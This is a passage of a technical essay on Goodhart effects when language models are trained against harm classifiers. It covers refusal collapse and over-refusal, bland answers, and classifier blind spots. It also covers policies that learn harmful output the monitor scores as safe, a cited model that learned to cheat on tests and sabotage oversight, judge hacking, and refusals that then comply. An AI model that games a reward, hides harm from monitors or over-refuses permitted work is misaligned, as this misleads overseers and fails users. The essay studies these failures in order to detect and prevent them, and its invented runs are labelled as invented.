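It is therefore more useful for a developer to call refusal collapse an omitted goal than an extremal error. A failure comes from an omitted goal if it would persist even with a classifier that was always right about harm. Such a classifier would solve the problem in the example with a 20% harm rate in the blind spot, but it would not stop the canned apologies, so for those the developer has to add usefulness to the objective.

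The form of the reward affects how much damage omitting a goal can do on harmless prompts. If a useful answer to an innocent question scores 0.003 and a refusal scores 0.0001, a penalty on the raw score hardly favours the refusal, but $-\ln s$ at $a = 1$ multiplies the odds of the refusal relative to the answer by 30. The Qwen team's guard-only reward scores both as safe, so it favours refusing only when the guard would not label the alternative safe. This may be another reason the model kept most of its Arena-Hard wins.

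### Why training finds refusals first

A policy can learn only from responses it produces. If the starting model refused 12.9% of the time on every prompt, about two-thirds of groups of eight responses would contain at least one refusal. Only 0.8% of groups would contain a response from the rare blind spot in the example above.

Refusing also moves the policy relatively little from the reference model. Raising the share of refusals from 12.9% to 96.6%, without changing the relative probabilities of different refusals, gives a KL divergence of about 1.8, compared with 6.9 for a policy that responded only from the 0.1% blind spot.

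A refusal also fits almost any harmful prompt, so the policy doesn't have to work out what a safe and useful reply would contain. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) says that if refusing is the least harmful behaviour, it is probably very easy to learn and hard to improve on. An empty answer would be simpler still, but Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, rule that out in their safety training by giving a missing answer a reward of zero.

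Once the policy refuses every time, the guard-only reward can't correct it, because eight safe responses give no training signal.

Refusals can spread to harmless prompts even when the training labels are correct. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. Their data paired harmful requests with refusals, and harmless requests that merely look risky with helpful answers. For each risky-looking request, they define a margin $m$, the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of the helpful answer. A small step of size $\eta$ that teaches the model to refuse *harmful* requests changes this margin by approximately

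$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; \bar g_{\text{harmful}} \big\rangle$$

Here $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients of the loss for refusing and for answering the harmless request, and $\bar g_{\text{harmful}}$ is the combined gradient from the harmful requests. If $\bar g_{\text{harmful}}$ aligns more closely with $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than with $g_{\text{help}}$, learning to refuse harmful requests makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless one.

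Chen and colleagues found this alignment in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an early open chat model from Meta. The gradients from different harmful requests were also very similar, so they added up, while those from harmless requests pointed in more varied directions. Although the study didn't train a model against a harm score, the same spillover is plausible in reinforcement learning that rewards refusals, because this also raises their log-probability. The spillover would not be a Goodhart effect, because it doesn't depend on any gap between the score and the goal.

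Many developers now guard against refusal collapse from the start. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, used a moderation score as the reward for answers to harmful prompts. They added harmless prompts with a helpfulness reward to prevent a collapse into strict refusals. The precaution shows that they expected the problem, but not how large it would have been otherwise.

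### Evasive and bland answers

There is much less evidence that training on a harm score makes a model's answers bland. The best-known observations are from 2022 and concern models trained on human comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* describes early policies that gave the same exaggerated responses to all remotely sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The paper attributes this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

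That project's labelling method may have contributed. Crowdworkers picked the *more harmful* of two responses, so the data contained little information about what makes an already harmless response better. The policy's harmlessness scores ended up in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, so the scoring model had few examples as harmless as the responses it had to score. This makes an extremal effect more plausible for bland advice than for plain refusals.

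*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes canned responses such as "I can't answer that" as completely harmless but undesirable, because they are neither transparent nor helpful. Crowdworkers in its tests were told to prefer a nuanced answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under that rule, the harmlessness rating of models trained with the older method declined late in training, probably because the models had become more evasive. Models trained with the paper's new method were almost never evasive. Whether extra evasiveness looks like an improvement therefore depends on the judges' instructions.

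These observations may not hold for current models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, but adds that such refusals have since become less prominent.

Lee and colleagues provide the most relevant recent evidence, because their reward discouraged refusals without rewarding good answers. They trained two chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a mixture of harmful, borderline and general prompts. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. On all other prompts, it was one minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal.

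Each model went through two training runs of 300 steps. In the table, "refusals" covers only harmless prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark designed to provoke refusals. The win rate is how often another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the trained model's answer to a general request above the original model's.

| Model and reward | Refusals, two runs | Win rate, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 28.7% | 50% by definition |
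| Llama-3.1-8B, probability reward | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with helpfulness added | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 17.9% | 50% by definition |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability reward | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with helpfulness added | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

With the probability reward, Llama refused fewer harmless prompts than before, but its answers to general requests became clearly worse, so refusals alone can't explain the decline. Adding a helpfulness score for the prompts that weren't harmful more than reversed the decline for Llama and reversed most of it for Qwen2.5.

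A second floor effect might explain the decline. An ordinary answer to an ordinary question already has a refusal probability near zero, so eight such answers get almost the same reward. Lee and colleagues used GRPO, which enlarges these small differences, so training may have favoured whichever answers looked slightly less like refusals, regardless of quality. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

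A lower win rate also doesn't show that the answers were bland, because they could instead have become less accurate, less complete or shorter. When trained with the helpfulness term, Llama gave shorter answers than the original model but won more often, so length alone is a poor measure of blandness.

Measures of diversity and relevance are even rarer. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, to continue text with low toxicity scores from Perspective. Their method turns scores into phrases such as "slightly toxic", trains the model to produce text that matches the phrase, and then asks for "nontoxic" text. The share of distinct three-word sequences fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. This doesn't rule out blandness, because a model can vary its wording and still say nothing specific.

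They also trained a dialogue model with numerical scores for harmlessness and helpfulness, an approach called SteerLM. The model became less harmful partly by becoming less helpful, for example by declining to answer or giving unrelated answers. They do not report how often it gave unrelated answers. Nobody appears to have directly measured relevance or the range of subjects in a recent training run that used a guard model as the reward, so blandness is a plausible side effect, but its size is unknown.

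### Text the classifier has not learned to judge

Optimisation can also produce text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the classifier may be confident about such text without good reason. In the toxicity experiment, Abadal Lloret and colleagues found that a KL penalty was important for avoiding a policy that had low toxicity but wrote only gibberish. They mention this in an appendix, without figures or samples. They did not need the penalty for summarisation or dialogue, perhaps because those experiments started from fine-tuned models with more clearly defined tasks.

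Perspective's low score for the gibberish was correct, because gibberish isn't toxic. The training objective was missing a goal of readable text. But the gibberish also warns that extremal error is possible, because the classifier has to extrapolate when a policy has drifted this far. A correct score for nonsense doesn't mean that the scores for other unfamiliar text are correct.

With the penalty, the text was only slightly less fluent on average. A larger language model gave it a perplexity of 12.3, compared with 11.3 for the original model's text. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 52% to 0.4%. Some of that drop may come from changes in Perspective, because the original model's figure is from earlier papers that used an older version. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored another method's output with the newer version, the average worst-case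 toxicity was 0.148 instead of the published 0.196.

Lee and colleagues looked for a case closer to the blind-spot example, in which a policy shifts towards harm that the classifier confidently misses. On an existing set of responses labelled by people, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A verdict counts as confident if Jev gives it a probability of at least 93%, so a confidently passed response has a harm score of at most 0.07.

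Qwen3Guard provided a separate measure of harm during training. In one of the main Llama runs, the share of responses to harmful prompts that it classified as unsafe fell from 10.3% in the first 50 steps to 3.0% in steps 150 to 299. The share that it classified as unsafe but Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54%, so this missed harm rose from about 14% to 18% of the responses Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe. As a share of all responses to harmful prompts, missed harm fell in all eleven runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, though in four of them the fall could have been due to chance. These runs resemble the step from n = 1 to n = 2 in the example, but they show no sign of the later increase, which might need stronger optimisation or might not happen at all.

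The result was different when Lee and colleagues replaced the probability with a verdict, a reward of 1 for any harm score below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Missed harm rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. This is surprising at first, because a verdict gives the same reward to all scores near zero and so should put less pressure on the blind spot.

The cut-off may explain the increase, because a harmful answer that scores 0.05 and a refusal that scores 0.001 both earn the full verdict reward, whereas a probability reward is still higher for the refusal. Differences between 0.001 and 0.05 may well reflect real differences in harm, so a developer who ignores them loses useful information. This explanation is untested, and the evidence for the increase comes from automated judges. The human audit covered only runs with the probability reward, and in those runs the judges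 greatly overstated the amount of missed harm.

The clearest candidate for an extremal effect came from two further Llama runs that used WildGuard's probability as the reward. In one run, the share of responses to harmful prompts that gpt-oss-120b labelled harmful but WildGuard confidently labelled harmless rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. The rise in the other run was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most of the responses behind the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

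WildGuard had little basis for judging such responses. Its training data contains thousands of refusals, but Feng and colleagues found no response to a harmful prompt that is labelled as both a refusal and harmful. A perfect harm classifier would have flagged these responses, so this failure, unlike refusal collapse, is an error in the score.

It is unclear how much harm was involved. Qwen3Guard classified 18 of the 310 late responses of this kind as unsafe, and nobody checked them by hand. On HarmBench, the attack success rate fell from 28.7% for the original model to 4.0% and 6.3% at the end of the two runs. But on StrongREJECT, another benchmark of harmful requests, the average harm score rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031.

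## Telling the three kinds of Goodhart effect apart in a training run

A classifier's errors can be random noise, or they can form a blind spot that the policy drifts into. Someone can also exploit the errors on purpose. This is the adversarial Goodhart effect, and a floor gives almost no protection against it.

### Users who choose what the classifier misjudges

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two adversarial cases. In "adversarial misalignment", an agent already has its own goal and selects cases knowing which metric the regulator will use. In a "cobra effect", the regulator's incentive changes the agent's goal. Trying to get harmful content out of a deployed model fits adversarial misalignment, while training a policy is closer to a cobra effect.

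In the misalignment case, the regulator's metric is $M_R = G_R + X$, where $G_R$ is the regulator's goal and $X$ is an error. The agent selects for $G_A \cdot X$, where $G_A$ is its own goal, so it favours cases that serve that goal and in which the error raises the metric. The error may be unrelated to the agent's goal across all cases, but the agent's selection makes the two correlated among the cases the regulator accepts.

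Suppose 100,000 responses include 1,000 harmful ones, and the classifier misses 50 of them. If users learn what it misses and obtain 200 more such responses, the number of missed harmful responses rises to 250. The average score falls slightly because the new responses score near zero. A harm rate that the developer measured on ordinary traffic therefore doesn't predict the rate among users who choose their inputs to get past the classifier.

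### A policy that earns reward for low-scoring harm

In the cobra effect, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the metric. A policy's failures are therefore clearly adversarial only if the policy has acquired a goal other than the metric, perhaps from a different part of its training.

Training on the harm score alone does not favour hidden harm over a harmless answer with the same score. But developers often add a reward for usefulness, which may be higher for complying with a harmful request than for refusing it. Suppose this reward is 0.3 higher for complying, the weight on harm is 1, the weight on KL is 0.1, and a refusal has a harm score of 0.001. Relative to the refusal, a plainly harmful response that scores 0.9 becomes about 400 times less likely, while a harmful response that also scores 0.001 becomes 20 times more likely.

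If the reward levels off at the floor, a harmful response that scores near zero gets about the same reward as a refusal, even if its score is slightly higher, so the reward doesn't discourage it. The limits of the scale also do little to restrict the scoring error. A certainly harmful response should score 1, so one that scores 0.001 is already off by 0.999.

A developer can reduce this pressure by rewarding usefulness only on harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues did this in four runs. The share of responses to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard labelled harmful but Jev confidently passed fell from between 1.0% and 1.4% to less than 0.5% in every run.

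Researchers have found that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor looks for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged its policies, which had 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, too weak for adversarial effects. That judgement is out of date for current models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning. The model's measured rates of deception about tools and of sabotaging oversight rose during training, while a baseline model's fell. Neither measure involved a harm classifier, so these results don't show how often a policy would learn to evade one.

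### The three effects side by side

| As optimisation grows | Regressional | Extremal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Keeps falling | Keeps falling, often to levels that were rare at the start | Reaches the near-zero band and may stay there |
| True harm | Falls by less than the score suggests, then levels off | Falls, then rises | Stays high or rises among low-scoring responses, perhaps only after testing |
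| Usefulness | Steady, unless errors cluster on a topic | Often falls as the text becomes stranger | Can stay high |
| What the floor changes | Little harm is left to remove, so most of a further drop is error | A penalty on the raw score weakens the pull, but best-of-n and logarithmic rewards don't | Almost nothing |
| More labelled data | Helps by reducing noise | Helps if the labels cover the current policy's responses | Helps until the adversary finds another gap |
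| A second classifier | Helps if its errors are independent | Helps if it learned from different text | Helps if the adversary can't test against it |
| A KL limit | Limits the wasted optimisation, but not the share that is error | Helps if the blind spot is far from the reference model | Doesn't restrain users and may not restrain the policy |

The table describes simple cases, such as regressional error that doesn't depend on how harmful a response is.

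A second classifier often helps less than expected, because classifiers make similar mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that of the 30 harmful responses Jev confidently passed on the labelled test set, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the two classifiers' errors were independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three. General-purpose models did no better on ten responses from the training runs that Jev had confidently passed and the final human labels marked harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one each. These ten were borderline, since the two annotators never agreed that any of them was harmful. Even so, agreement between classifiers is weak evidence that a response is safe.

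A more accurate classifier can still limit the damage. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to solve school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge that saw the solution but not the correct answer. For a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, these are the shares of wrong answers that three judges from the same family accepted:

| Judge | Before training | Late in training |
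|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% |

Even the best judge accepted about three times as many wrong answers as it had at the start. Better evaluation may also help only up to a point. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that a capable enough agent could degrade the evaluation itself, rather than just exploit a fixed evaluation that the developer can still improve. Freezing the classifier prevents this within a single run, but it could become a concern if the developer later trains a new classifier on text that the policy wrote or labelled.

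A KL limit restricts how far the policy moves, but hidden harm may require very little movement. Raising its share from 0.1% to 2% of responses, while keeping the relative probabilities of all other responses the same, gives a KL divergence of only 0.04, compared with 1.8 for the refusal collapse described earlier. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes more generally that distance from the starting model is useful when it is informative about the evaluator's error. This condition plausibly holds for gibberish but is much less likely to hold for fluent text with harmful content.

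### What to record at each checkpoint

To tell the effects apart, a developer needs several readings from the same run. At each checkpoint, the policy should answer a fixed set of prompts that it hasn't trained on, including harmful requests, ordinary ones, and harmless ones that look risky. The developer then records:

- the training score, both its average and its distribution on a logarithmic scale;
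- the score from an independent classifier that has no role in training or in choosing checkpoints;
- human labels on a sample stratified by score;
- the refusal rate on harmless prompts;
- diversity, such as the share of distinct three-word sequences and the range of subjects in answers to the same prompt;
- the KL divergence from the reference model.

Refusals and diversity belong on the list because a policy can exploit a reward without producing anything harmful. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied safety questions about images, lists over-refusal and template collapse among the main failures. KL divergence is best compared only within one training method, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for a similar improvement.

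A single checkpoint can be misleading. In one of Lee and colleagues' Llama runs, with GPT-4o mini as the judge of harm, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 73% at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300.

The measured effect of training also depends on the sampling settings. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of problems solved by Wang's larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose by 23 percentage points when it sampled its answers at random. When it always chose the most likely next token, the gain was 3.5 points, which could have been chance. Training had mostly made the random samples more like the answers the model was already most likely to give. A harm rate can fall for the same reason, which is why measuring it at more than one sampling setting is useful.

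Labellers should see extra responses from the lowest score range, where a blind spot would appear, and from cases where the two classifiers disagree. The developer then weights each group by its real share of the output. Lee and colleagues' audit shows both the method and its weakness. Among responses that Jev and Qwen3Guard both passed, annotators labelled 15 refusals and 83 other responses. Refusals made up 94.5% of this group in training. The published figures imply that two of the 83 were harmful and none of the refusals were, which gives

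$$0.945 \times \frac{0}{15} + 0.055 \times \frac{2}{83} \approx 0.13\%$$

But finding no harm in 15 refusals shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 18% of refusals are harmful. The low estimate therefore depends on assuming that text that looks like a refusal is harmless. That assumption would be unsafe in the WildGuard runs, where some refusals went on to comply.

Missed harm can grow as a share of all harm while shrinking in amount. Lee and colleagues call this "concentration", and they call a rise in the amount "escape". To test for escape, they compare the amount of missed harm in the first 50 steps with the amount in steps 150 to 299. They compute a confidence interval for the change by resampling whole prompts, because eight responses to one prompt are not independent. A run passes if the amount clearly falls and fails if it clearly rises. Any other result goes to human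 labellers.

Total harm can fall even when escape occurs. In the WildGuard run where missed harm roughly doubled, its share of all the harm that gpt-oss-120b found rose from 10% to 66%. Dividing the amount of missed harm by its share, before and after, shows that total harm fell from about 10% to 3% of responses to harmful prompts. WildGuard couldn't detect most of the remaining harm, so further training against it would have had little left to remove.

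### Three invented runs

The following readings are invented. All three runs start from the same model, and each harm rate is about as precise as an estimate from 4,000 randomly chosen responses.

| Run and step | Training score | Independent score | Harm, human labels | Refusals, harmless prompts | Distinct three-word sequences | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0080 | 0.0090 | 0.80% | 4% | 0.85 | 0 |
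| A, 100 | 0.0030 | 0.0060 | 0.52% | 4% | 0.85 | 2 |
| A, 200 | 0.0012 | 0.0058 | 0.50% | 5% | 0.84 | 5 |
| A, 300 | 0.0005 | 0.0057 | 0.50% | 5% | 0.84 | 9 |
| B, 100 | 0.0020 | 0.0035 | 0.30% | 5% | 0.83 | 4 |
| B, 200 | 0.0008 | 0.0060 | 0.60% | 7% | 0.70 | 15 |
| B, 300 | 0.0003 | 0.0150 | 1.90% | 9% | 0.52 | 40 |
| C, 100 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 | 0.30% | 3% | 0.85 | 3 |
| C, 200 | 0.0015 | 0.0028 | 0.45% | 2% | 0.85 | 5 |
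| C, 300 | 0.0015 | 0.0027 | 0.90% | 2% | 0.85 | 6 |

**Run A** looks like regressional Goodhart. After step 100, the training score falls to a sixth of its value, but the independent score and the harm rate hardly move. Little else changes, so training is probably selecting for wording differences that only the training classifier responds to.

However, the 0.50% harm rate here is based on 20 harmful responses, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 0.8%. A small blind spot could be growing within that range while other harm declines. If so, the extra labels from the lowest score range should show it first. The harm rate may also have levelled off at the labellers' false alarm rate.

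The training method, rather than the classifier, may also have reached its limit. Wang tested this by repeating the training with a reward for answers that were actually correct. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points, more than under any judge, so the judges had been limiting its progress. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no clear gain even with this reward, so the judges alone couldn't explain its lack of progress. No perfect reward exists for harm, but a short run against a more accurate classifier would be a similar check.

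**Run B** has the pattern of an extremal effect. Harm falls and then rises to more than twice its starting level, while the training score keeps improving. Diversity drops and the KL divergence grows quickly, so the policy is producing text unlike the reference model's. If harm had kept falling while refusals rose sharply, an omitted goal would be a better explanation.

At step 200 the diagnosis would still have been uncertain, because the rise from 12 harmful responses to 24 could be chance. The independent score and the drop in diversity would have been reasons to stop and label more responses. By step 300 the rise is clear, but its cause is still uncertain. The developer could label the new responses, retrain the classifier on them and resume training. Low-scoring harm that returns in a different form after each retraining might suggest an adversary, but a policy with no aims of its own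 could also keep finding new blind spots in the classifier by trial and error.

In **run C**, both classifiers' scores are far below their starting values, but harm has returned to its starting level. The text is as varied as before, refusals have declined, and the policy has moved relatively little. Without human labels, run C would look like the best of the three. These results would be expected if the policy earns reward for harmful answers in the near-zero band.

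The same readings could come from a blind spot that both classifiers share. One useful test is to remove any usefulness reward on harmful prompts and train again from step 100. If the hidden harm doesn't return, that reward was probably the source of the pressure, though this wouldn't show whether the policy had anything like an aim of its own. The test is also worth breaking down by subject. In Lee and colleagues' two runs with a safe/unsafe verdict from Jev as the reward, missed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points on medical and mental-health prompts but by only about 1 point on the rest. (Qwen3Guard's labels showed this pattern, but those of gpt-oss-120b did not confirm it.)

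Outside users can't have caused the result in run C, because the prompts were fixed. Their influence appears after release. If low-scoring harm increases in real traffic while the model is unchanged and its results on the fixed prompts stay the same, the change must come from the inputs.

Demski and Garrabrant expect adversaries to wait until testing is over. A policy that did this would be much harder to find, because its readings could look like those of run A, or better. So these readings can reveal an adversarial effect but can't rule one out.

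## Restraining the training and deciding when to stop

Some failures don't show up in the measurements, so restraining training from the start is safer than relying on noticing a problem. The easiest restraint is to change the reward so that it ignores meaningless differences between scores.

### A threshold on the penalty

A thresholded penalty replaces the harm score $s$ with $\max(0,\, s - t)$. Responses that score below $t$ receive no penalty, and above $t$ the penalty rises with $s$ at the same rate as before. The natural choice for $t$ is the score below which the labelled harm rate stops falling.

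Suppose 1% of a model's responses score above 0.1 and half of those are harmful. The other responses have the harm rates from the invented table of labelled bins: 3% for the 4% of responses between 0.01 and 0.1, 0.4% for the 30% between 0.001 and 0.01, and 0.15% for the 65% below 0.001, of which 20 points score below 0.0001. The overall harm rate is 0.84%. Under a very strong penalty, the best policy drops nearly everything above $t$ and keeps the rest in the same proportions:

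| $t$ | Responses kept | True harm | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.34% | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 0.23% | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 65% | 0.15% | 0.43 |
| 0.0001 | 20% | 0.15% | 1.61 |

With $t$ at 0.1, more than twice as much harm remains as with $t$ at 0.001. Lowering $t$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 removes another 45% of the reference model's responses without reducing harm. Even in the step from 0.01 to 0.001, only one in 250 of the responses removed is harmful, so a developer who values variety might reasonably choose 0.01.

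A threshold mainly addresses the regressional effect, since training no longer selects for noise below $t$. Training also no longer favours a blind spot just because its scores are the very lowest. In the earlier best-of-n example, true harm reached 12.8% at n = 1,000. If all scores of 0.001 or less count as ties and the developer breaks ties at random, true harm stays at 0.32%.

But a threshold does nothing about hidden harm, and its level has to be measured again as the policy's writing changes.

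With GRPO, the developer should leave out the division by the group's standard deviation as well as setting a threshold. If the threshold $t$ is 0.001, four responses with scores of 0.0008, 0.0009, 0.0010 and 0.0011 have penalties of 0, 0, 0 and 0.0001. The division turns these into advantages of 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last, which are the same advantages they would get if the last response had exceeded the threshold by far more.

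A limit on the average harm score works similarly, because the weight on harm shrinks once the average is below the limit.

### Rewards for usefulness

A model can still easily get its harm score below a threshold by refusing. Refusal collapse happens because the reward omits usefulness, so the remedy is to add it, as the Qwen team did in its hybrid reward.

Kim and Kumar mixed harmful and harmless prompts for this reason when they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the highest score that OpenAI's Moderation API gave the answer in any harm category. The helpfulness reward was the average of a reward model's score and a rating from GPT-5-mini. Their method, SEAR, adds a reward for reasoning that explores the harmful reading of a harmful prompt before the model gives a safe answer. They hoped this would make the model better at telling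 harmful requests from harmless ones.

Once a safety reward levels off, any other reward in the objective can dominate training. Kim and Kumar added a reward for harmful reasoning to a reward for safe answers on harmful prompts. The safety of the answers levelled off early, and the reward for harmful reasoning then dominated. The reasoning became more harmful even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Leaving out responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score made the reasoning less harmful instead, because safe reasoning and safe answers tend to go together. The version that worked computed separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer and applied each only to its own part of the text.

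Kim and Kumar measured over-refusal with the quadratic mean of two scores: the model's success at resisting attacks and its compliance with harmless requests that look risky. The result was 0.892 for a model trained without the reasoning reward and 0.930 for SEAR. The measure is lenient, since a model that refused everything would still score 0.71. All the versions they trained used the same harmless prompts, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reasoning reward. In another test, they forced the models to start from harmful reasoning and scored the answers with the Moderation API, which had also provided the training reward. SEAR did best, but this test can't detect harm that the API misses.

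Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot v$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness and $v$ is safety. The safety score reflects how serious a violation is, unlike the output of an ordinary harm classifier. A response can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers safe alternatives.

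Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one of which used a new method. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and another model graded the responses. The new method improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and made little difference on benign and malicious ones. It also made safe responses to malicious prompts more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale. However, it was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

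They also asked people to judge responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy:

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated safe, controlled comparison | 87% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful, controlled comparison | 30% | 53% |
| Rated safe, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 32% | 56% |

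The last two rows compare models that differ in many other ways. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports the same improvements in safety and helpfulness. These are good results for the combined reward, but one response in ten is still rated unsafe or borderline unsafe, so the harm score is well above the floor.

When the harm score $s$ is near zero, adding the usefulness reward $h$ to the harmlessness reward $v = 1 - s$ has nearly the same effect as multiplying them. Lowering $s$ from 0.001 to 0.00001 raises the sum by 0.00099 and the product by at most that much, while raising $h$ by 0.1 increases either by about 0.1. Further gains in reward therefore come mostly from usefulness, even for a harmful answer that the classifier wrongly scores near zero.

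The choice between subtracting and multiplying matters more for high harm scores. Suppose usefulness can reach 5 and the developer subtracts the harm score. A certainly harmful answer, with a harm score of 1 and a usefulness of 4, gets a reward of 3, while a safe alternative with a usefulness of 2 gets at most 2. With multiplication, the harmful answer gets zero. But a useless refusal also gets zero, so multiplication works only if good refusals count as somewhat useful.

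Combining the rewards before GRPO divides by the standard deviation also prevents tiny differences in harm from having a large effect on the advantage. If the four responses with harm scores from 0.0008 to 0.0011 also range in usefulness from 0.2 to 0.8, the standard deviation of the combined reward is about 0.22. The difference of 0.0003 in harm then changes the advantage by about 0.001, instead of 2.7. The developer loses this protection by standardising each reward separately before adding them.

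### Shifting weight away from goals already met

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, do standardise each reward separately, but then reduce the weight of rewards that are close to their maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each reward's weight by

$$(1 - m)^{\gamma}$$

where $m$ is the reward's average over the current batch on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the effect. At $\gamma = 0$, the weights stay fixed.

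SA-MRPO was tested on mathematics and programming. In one experiment, a model learned to give short, correct answers. Compared with fixed weights, SA-MRPO raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 22.8% to 26.6%, but the average answer grew from 333 to 459 tokens, even though the length goal had already been met. The method has no rule to stop a goal that has been met from getting worse again, and such a decline matters more for harm than for length.

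Applied to a harm score, SA-MRPO could even encourage plainly harmful responses. Suppose the average harm score is 0.008 and the average usefulness is 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.75$, the value that did well in some of the experiments, the factor is 0.027 for safety and 0.50 for usefulness. Now take the earlier group of eight, in which the one harmful response had an advantage of −2.65 for safety, and suppose its usefulness advantage is 1. With equal fixed weights, the total is −1.65 and training discourages the response. With SA-MRPO, the total is about +0.43 and training encourages it. By the formula that Wang and colleagues derive for such reversals, the sign changes at

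$$\gamma^{*} = \frac{\ln 2.65}{\ln(0.4/0.008)} \approx 0.25$$

The problem is that the weight depends on the average harm score, which can be as low as 0.008 even when eight responses in a thousand are certainly harmful. A threshold suits harm better because it ignores small differences without weakening the penalty on high scores. False alarms can also keep the average high, in which case SA-MRPO treats them as room for improvement and keeps the weight high.

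Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, take the opposite approach and try to restore a training signal when every response in a group has the maximum reward. They used mathematics problems that the starting model solved eight times out of eight. They asked the model for two deliberately wrong solutions to each problem, then put these in the group with a reward of 0. With this method, a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 31.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 28.9 with ordinary GRPO, and one with 4 billion averaged 41.2, compared with 38.7.

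Other ways of restoring a signal did worse. Adding only imaginary rewards of 0 to the calculation gave all the real solutions positive advantages, but the larger model's average fell to between 32.4 and 36.6. Replacing the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one also made both models worse, so a larger advantage is not necessarily more informative.

For harm scores, this is a reason not to magnify differences between responses near zero. A mathematics problem has a verifiable answer, so the added solutions are known to be wrong. No such check shows that a response scoring 0.0011 is worse than one scoring 0.0008. Adding deliberately harmful responses would at least create a difference that the classifier can detect. But in a group with two such responses and six that score near zero, each of the six gets an advantage of 0.58, including any harmful one that the classifier has missed.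 Making such harmful responses rarer also has little benefit if the model almost never writes them unprompted. It is usually better to skip a group when all its responses score below the threshold.

### Limits on optimisation strength

KL penalties mainly address extremal effects. They also limit useful changes and do little against fluent responses whose harm is hidden. Removing only the harmful 0.8% of responses would take a KL divergence of about 0.008. Training is never that precise, but a run whose KL divergence has reached 10 has mostly changed things other than the harmful responses.

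In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) show that a weak KL penalty can fail completely. They used Dr.GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, to train models to summarise forum posts, with a gold reward model in place of human judgement. With a KL weight of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed. That weight can't be carried over to a harm score, because the right weight depends on the scale of the reward.

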